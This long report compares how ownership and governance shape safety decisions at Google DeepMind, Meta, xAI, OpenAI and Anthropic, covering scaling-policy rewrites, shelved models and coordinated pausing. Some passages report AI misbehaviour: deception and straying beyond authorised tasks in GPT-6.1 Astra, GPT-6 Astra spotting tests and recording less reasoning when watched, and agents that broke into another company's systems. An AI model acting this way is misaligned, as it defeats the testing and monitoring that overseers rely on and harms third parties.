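ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made Google fear for its search business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind.

Explaining the merger to staff, Hassabis wrote that building more capable AI safely and responsibly required them "to work with greater speed" and to simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said one team with Google's computing resources behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023) described the merger in Bloomberg as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. The company's account and the reporters' are both about speed and differ mainly in tone.

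The merger gave Hassabis a larger staff and more computing power, but also new obligations. He told employees that they would work closely with Google's product divisions, and he added a vice-president of product to his leadership team. A new scientific board drawn from the merged groups would oversee the direction of research. Two years after Hassabis gave up on legal independence, his laboratory was responsible for Gemini, the model that much of Google's business would come to depend on.

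### Limits on publishing

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's foundation models, and published it in 2017. Rivals, including OpenAI, built products on it before Google did. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much more reluctant to publish.

Current and former employees told the newspaper that papers of interest to competitors now faced stricter review. Managers held some back for up to six months and blocked others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The restrictions covered sensitive information about Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers described the company holding back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

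Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, which it discloses under a separate policy.

Keeping a training method secret for six months is ordinary commercial behaviour, and people who think AI is advancing too quickly may welcome it. In January 2026 Hassabis said that a retreat from open research was one of the things slowing the industry down, and Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, suggests that such limits might act as natural guardrails. But when a company suppresses a result because it makes its own model look bad, customers and regulators lose information they need to judge the model, without anyone else becoming safer.

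In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported.

An independent board might have protected researchers' freedom to publish, though this is far from certain. OpenAI had a nonprofit board when it stopped publishing the details of its main models.

### What DeepMind's staff could do about it

The ban on military use was the next condition to weaken. In 2018, after employees protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-signed the blog post explaining the new policy. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

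In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were well under 1 percent of Google's roughly 190,000 employees, most of whose work doesn't involve Gemini, whereas almost all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

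Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recalls sending Hassabis a proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not sign, and that the final contract restricted the Pentagon even less than OpenAI's did. He resigned in June. This is one side's account, but it describes a real limit on Hassabis's position, because a unit's chief executive can forward a proposal about a government contract without having the authority to decide on it.

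A group of DeepMind employees in London began a union drive in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. A recognised union could make Google negotiate with its members, whereas Google can ignore an open letter. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides were still arguing in August about which staff the union would represent.

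On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, where he would have few direct reports. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes his explanation that AGI was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". No one replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

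Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day.

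Peers is probably right about the daily work. But Hassabis had a reputation for defending research that made no money. Some former colleagues told Reuters that he often put science ahead of revenue and had made a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives. Allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. According to a source cited by The Indian Express, leaders of Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, were pleased with Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected him to steer Gemini towards products. Google had commercial reasons to want that focus, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was then overdue.

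Other researchers left, including Jumper, who moved to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini and went to OpenAI. Google replied in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and that more than 90 percent of candidates accepted its offers. Those figures can be accurate even though prominent researchers left, since a few departures barely affect them.

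Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company, on the day of Hassabis's announcement, to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. They set it up as a public benefit corporation. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and suggested that this was harder at a public company. Google will be both an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud provider, so it will have some of the practical influence that Amazon has at Anthropic.

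### Meta and its majority voter

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13 percent of the company. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him roughly 61 percent of the votes and lets him elect every director. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving each share one vote. In 2019, investors outside the company's leadership cast more than four-fifths of their votes for the proposal, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it.

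Zuckerberg used this freedom to pay for research with no obvious product. In 2013 he hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to start a laboratory called FAIR. Its researchers published most of their work and gave away their software, including PyTorch, which much of the industry uses to build models. The laboratory had no independent body to protect its mission, so its freedom depended on Zuckerberg continuing to value its work.

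FAIR's position weakened as language models became products. Its researchers built the first Llama model, which Meta released to academics in February 2023. That month Zuckerberg set up a separate product group for generative AI, which took over the later versions of Llama. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left the following month.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR and the product teams. In October he cut about 600 jobs there, some at FAIR, but spared the small group building Meta's most advanced models. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company.

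LeCun left Meta partly over a scientific disagreement. He had argued for years that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Zuckerberg was spending enormous sums on language models, and he could change Meta's research priorities on his own. A founder may well have good reason to stop funding research he no longer believes in, and a board with a public mission might have made the same choice.

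Meta's policy on model weights changed in a similar way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. From July 2023, Meta let most businesses download Llama's weights and use them for free. A year later, Zuckerberg published a defence of openness, arguing that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that Meta could afford to give them away because it did not depend on income from selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Muse Spark, the first large model from Wang's organisation, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

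Critics of open weights worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so they have reason to prefer the new policy. Researchers and small companies that relied on Llama lost a lot. Meta had made no binding commitment to either group, and neither could contest the decision.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI's purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report. Delaware's reporting rule, which covers Anthropic and OpenAI, is looser.

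The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, compared AI companies in July 2025. It also reports that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, but Delaware's cannot. If so, xAI began with a form of public supervision that Anthropic has never had.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC found and MediaPost described in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. xAI did not announce the change, and CNBC did not report it until August 2025. The institute's comparison still listed xAI as a benefit corporation more than a year after the change. A legal duty to the public does little to constrain owners who can remove it without the public noticing. OpenAI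 could not change its mission so quietly, because the Foundation and California's attorney general would have to know first.

Musk then merged xAI with two of his other companies. xAI acquired X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classifies both deals as transactions between entities under common control, which means that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. Minority shareholders therefore had to trust that Musk, or whoever advised him, had been fair to both sides, without the bargaining over price that would take place between companies with different owners.

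The second merger gave xAI a parent, SpaceX, whose rockets support a profitable satellite internet service, Starlink. Starlink brought in nearly 70 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

SpaceX went public in June 2026. Fortune (2026) calculated that the company had already promised more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it hoped to raise, partly to repay debt held by investors in xAI, leaving less than $18 billion for AI. That would cover the AI business's losses for less than two years if they continued at the first quarter's rate. Musk would then need money from Starlink, new investors or lenders.

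New investors would have little power over Musk. His class B shares carry ten votes each, and he held about 85 percent of the votes before SpaceX's offering. The prospectus estimated that he would hold 82.3 percent afterwards if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX announced that they had. If he sold nothing, other shareholders would need more than four and a half times as many votes as they now have to end his majority in a general vote.

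Class B holders elect a majority of SpaceX's directors on their own, so Musk can choose most of the board for as long as he holds most of the class B votes, even if he loses his majority of all votes. As long as he keeps that majority, he can choose the other directors too. SpaceX has told investors that, as a controlled company, it will use the exemptions from Nasdaq's governance rules. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up* (2026) notes that the charter also allows Musk to run businesses that compete with SpaceX.

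Anthropic's founders have similar protection from outside investors. Unlike Musk, who can act alone, they need four of the seven to agree, and a trust elects other directors.

### Steady money and fast decisions

A rich parent company can support research for longer than most investors would. DeepMind worked for years on problems such as protein folding without having to persuade new investors every eighteen months. Axios reports that Google has funded its AI expansion with proportionally less debt than the other large cloud companies. Google can also make money from its chips, cloud services and products when Gemini is not the best model available, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on the quality of their models. In principle, that gives Google more room to hold back a model it is worried about.

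When Google fell behind in 2023 and 2026, it reorganised the laboratory to move faster. A parent company's money frees a laboratory from the pressure to raise its next funding round, but the parent has its own shareholders and competitors. Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent on the day of the August reshuffle.

Controllers also decide quickly. Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI organisation in a few months, while OpenAI needed more than a year to agree its new structure with two attorneys general. A controller convinced that a model was dangerous could stop it just as quickly, without first persuading investors or a divided board. If they agreed, Page and Brin could do the same at Alphabet, because they still hold just over half the votes. Brin has returned from retirement to work on Gemini, and DeepMind engineers describe him as very involved.

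Concentrated control is a problem when the controller is wrong. Directors at Meta and SpaceX may advise Zuckerberg and Musk, but each can replace his directors. Shareholders can sue over disloyalty or sell their stock, but neither remedy addresses safety unless the danger also threatens the share price. Employees can leave, and at DeepMind they may eventually bargain through a union. The other constraints come from outside the company, through regulators, courts and customers. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have their own weaknesses, but each gives people other than the chief executive formal power and a reason to ask questions.

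### Does ownership change safety practice?

The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In July 2025, Anthropic received 2.64, a C+, on a scale where 4 is an A. OpenAI scored 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission guardians, both scored higher than the three without one.

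The grades are weaker evidence than they look. Governance is one of the six areas that the experts assess, so Anthropic and OpenAI earned some of their lead by having unusual structures. The institute's description of Anthropic praises a design "fine-tuned for the ability to handle extreme events", but that describes the design's purpose, and no such event had yet tested it. The panel also had the wrong legal form for xAI.

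Scores also vary widely among the companies without guardians. Google DeepMind scored 0.70 points more than Meta but only 0.34 less than OpenAI. If a guardian were the main influence on safety practice, Google DeepMind should score closer to Meta. Its founders' long-standing interest in AGI and its risks and Google's experience with regulators may explain more of the gap.

Founders' beliefs seriously complicate the whole comparison. Anthropic's founders already wanted to build AI more cautiously when they created a trust, and they would probably have spent more than Meta on safety research under any legal form. Their structure may help preserve that attitude under pressure, but a single year's grade is not enough to separate the effect of the structure from that of the people who chose it.

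Business strategy affects the scores too. A company that gives away its model weights, as Meta did at the time, cannot monitor how people use its models or withdraw access from someone who abuses them. Companies with the most capable models encounter some dangers first and have more reason to test for them. An index that relies largely on published documents will give a higher score to a company that describes its safety work in detail than to one that does the same work and says little. Five companies are too few to adjust for all of this statistically.

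Lévesque's conclusion that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all eventually favour financial interest is consistent with the index. Anthropic could normally do more safety work than Google and still put its financial interest first once the financial cost reached the same level. The Pentagon agreements support part of her argument, since OpenAI signed one even though it has a guardian, and Google and xAI, which have none, signed them too.

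Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in 2023, setting out which dangers they would test for and how they would respond. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Companies with guardians thus moved earlier, but the others caught up, at least in publishing frameworks, mostly because they had promised to at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. xAI produced its first draft nine months after it stopped being a benefit corporation.

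## Safety decisions that cost money in 2026: delayed models, shelved releases and refused contract terms

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised in September 2023 not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Keeping that promise would have been very expensive if a profitable model had failed the test. Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026. That same month, its talks with the US defence department broke down over how the military could use Claude. In September, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, and in November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next one.

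### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

The old policy matched dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below such a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than safeguards.

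Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also introduced nonbinding public safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

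The remaining promises to delay models depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits these promises to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival near that level has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

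Anthropic has not promised to delay if a rival is close behind with weak safeguards, or with safeguards that outsiders cannot assess. That is probably the most common situation in a competitive market. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The "highly capable" threshold may not be far off. In November METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had allowed to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NPR reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic's managers decide whether it matters that METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, while the policy compares progress in overall capability with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

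Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. According to a RAND report it cited, the strictest level of security against theft was "currently not possible" for a company alone. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

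That last argument is serious but also very convenient for a company with a product to sell. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it had met ASL-3 at what it called reasonable cost. It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had become expensive. In its defence, Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, so it could have kept the promise in name by writing easy requirements for them, but it chose to withdraw the promise openly.

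The revision cost Anthropic no revenue and made it easier to avoid caution in the future, but it lost the company some credibility. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

### Who approves a release

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, propose changes to it. The changes need approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this rule in February, its directors accepted the weaker promise when the trust had not yet filled a majority of board seats. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

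The directors have less say in decisions about particular models. Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and they tell the board and the trust afterwards.

One exception concerns the argument that AI poses a high risk but Anthropic's own model adds little to it, because rivals' models would pose much the same danger anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report, which gives the trust a veto it lacks over most of the company's affairs. But the managers who prepare the report have considerable influence over how much it appears to rely on the argument. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.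 All of these powers come from a voluntary policy that the board can change.

Investors could not easily have learned this from the prospectus. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

At OpenAI the equivalent document is the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt the release. In 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). So at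 both companies the chief executive normally makes the decision, under a framework that lets the company be less cautious if its rivals are.

### The Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies gained access to Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir in November 2024. Early in 2026, Anthropic resisted terms that would have allowed the Pentagon to use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After negotiations failed in February, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", NPR reports. Such a label can shut a supplier out of defence work and gives military contractors a reason to avoid its products.

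NPR attributes the refusal to the company and does not mention the board or the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts only for consistency with a policy on catastrophic risk, which is unlikely to cover the surveillance of citizens. Senior managers therefore seem to have made the decision on other grounds.

What they gave up is hard to quantify. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so any sales it lost to the designation were small compared with its growth elsewhere. But the managers could not have known that in February, and a hostile government can harm a company in other ways.

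Anthropic kept its model out of uses it objected to, but OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon, so the military could turn to them instead. Anthropic may have affected who supplied the technology more than what the Pentagon could do with it.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, questioned whether Anthropic should have been doing military work at all. Palantir's software helps the military choose targets, and she asked NPR, "What part of that is AI for humanity?" Anthropic had accepted military customers and refused only two uses.

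### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

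Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. Jain's public explanation leaves it unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee intervened. The committee could have influenced the decision without voting, since managers who expect it to halt a release have a reason to withdraw the model first.

The shelving came at a bad time for OpenAI, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and thezvi soon judged it clearly the best model on offer. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not come out until November. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, so it probably lost part of a lead rather than a large share of its income. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

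OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because the model, GPT-6 Astra, was so good at hacking, 80,000 Hours reports, and used the time for security work and further tests. The testers found that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI still released it.

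The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will hold back a model with bad results but may release one with inconclusive results. That distinction increasingly favours release as models get better at recognising tests. By contrast, when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had dangerous capabilities, its old policy required stronger safeguards until the company could rule them out.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

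On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

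Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, without naming the board or the trust. The directors did know about the delay, because a majority of them had to sign Anthropic's October prospectus. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month".

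Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

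The gap between six weeks and three days makes sense because Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model, while its researchers kept running experiments and improving existing models. This also limits the commercial cost, because the chips can be used for other work and customers still get new products. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on 9 November, in the middle of the delay. The forecast also leaves out part of the benefit. If better security prevents a theft of the weights, it is worth having even if it barely changes when someone builds a more dangerous model.

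Amodei announced two other measures that may matter more. Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, which keeps finished products off general sale. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Alignment and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

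Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, so the change cannot be independently checked. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and was now refining them, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches is also sceptical but believes the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This risk is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it does not show how long the delay would have been without safety concerns.

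Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had predicted to NPR that Anthropic's share price would react when safety decisions hurt the bottom line. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the six-week delay, though it is better evidence that they did not consider it a serious loss.

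### When one company pauses and its rival does not

Longer pauses would be more expensive, because customers can evidently switch within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. thezvi attributes this partly to Astra's quality and to complaints about Claude. Amodei estimated in October that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Claude Mythos from general release.

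Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Companies A and B must each decide whether to pause for safety work. If both continue, each earns $10 billion but expects $5 billion of harm from accidents, lawsuits and public anger. If both pause, each earns $9 billion and expects only $1 billion of harm. If just one pauses, it loses customers and earns $6 billion while its rival earns $13 billion, and each expects $4 billion of harm. Subtracting the harm from the earnings gives the results below, in billions of dollars.

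| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| A continues | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If company B pauses, company A gets $9 billion by continuing and $8 billion by pausing. If B continues, A gets $5 billion by continuing and $2 billion by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so they both continue and get $5 billion each when they could have had $8 billion each by pausing. The figures include only harm to the companies, and the public's losses could be far greater.

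A $4 billion penalty for continuing would change the result, because pausing would then pay better whatever the rival did. A promise to pause if the other company does could also help, but only if each can check what the other is doing. Anthropic's conditional commitments are weak on this point because they require strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic may never have.

Companies may also disagree about whether a mutual pause is the best outcome, because each may think it is the safest company to lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes an 80 percent chance of things going well if Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but not every laboratory that applies it to itself can be right.

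### Proposals for slowing down together

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a joint scheme well before most of these events. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work, and the others learn of the result and pause related work. They resume once they have adequate precautions. Developers could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because the law required it.

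By 2026 people in the industry usually spoke of "pacing the frontier", meaning controlling when AI above a certain level of capability arrives. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' own temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

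Amodei made a fuller proposal in September. Evaluators would first work inside each company, then laboratories in democratic countries would coordinate, and China would eventually take part. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

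In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Because all the companies would bear the cost, no American firm would lose ground to another by waiting. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with a model only slightly behind the newest. That is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's estimates are similar but come from the same group's model, so they are not independent support.

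Lifland and colleagues want to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

OpenAI's leaders published a different idea on the same day as Amodei's essay. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The two suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

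As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it will accept most limits on the pace of development only if they apply to the whole industry. It is asking for a legal limit on the activity its business plan depends on. Amodei may well be sincere, and a common limit would also protect Anthropic from being the only company to slow down.

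### The antitrust lawsuit

American law lets a company slow down on its own, but courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to do so, because customers usually lose when rivals jointly hold back products. Good intentions are a weak defence: in 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the four companies whose leaders had publicly endorsed a slowdown. The subscribers allege that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. To win, they will need to prove an agreement, since rivals may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately and say so in public. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's decision to delay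 pretraining would be easy to defend as independent choices.

A company takes the least legal risk when it pauses alone, but that is also when it is most likely to lose customers to competitors. Alaga and Schuett had already identified antitrust law as an obstacle to coordinated pausing.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

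The experts' caution is understandable, because a few companies dominate the frontier and discussions about when to release a model could easily turn into discussions about markets and prices. Guidance would let the companies exchange information about dangers or test methods with more confidence. But it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, so a company's lawyers might still advise against any agreement on release dates. Legislation like Amodei's waiting period would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private agreement.

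### Oversight, good judgement or good business

In the public accounts of these four decisions, no board or mission guardian overrules a manager. Anthropic's policy revision most clearly required directors' approval, and it loosened a restriction on management. Guardians may have influenced the other three decisions in private, and OpenAI's committee had the power to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But cautious managers could have made the same choices at a company without a guardian.

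The managers deserve some credit. OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had failed its tests, even though a strong new competitor was on sale. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence that managers acted on principle, because the government punished the company for it and three rivals accepted the business.

Caution also served the companies' commercial interests. Businesses do not want to buy a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already in trouble over agents that had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable property, so protecting them from theft serves shareholders as well as the public. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as recalling that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice,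 and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them it was the reason.

Mixed motives do not make the decisions worse, and a company is more likely to stay careful while caution is profitable. Caution is harder when a model works well, sells well and mainly endangers people who are not customers. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which the trust supported, came closer to that case than any of the four decisions, but the company believed it was ahead of its rivals. Waiting while a careless rival caught up would be much harder, and Anthropic's revised policy does not commit it to wait.

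## Can corporate structure protect a mission? The arguments compared

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to give way when the mission becomes expensive, because a company has to raise money, keep its partners and pay its staff in equity. The safety decisions of 2026 fit this expectation, since no guardian publicly overruled a manager in any of them. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may be too timid, but argue, mainly from the case of an ice cream company, that they can also be too bold and harm both investors and the mission.

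### Ben & Jerry's

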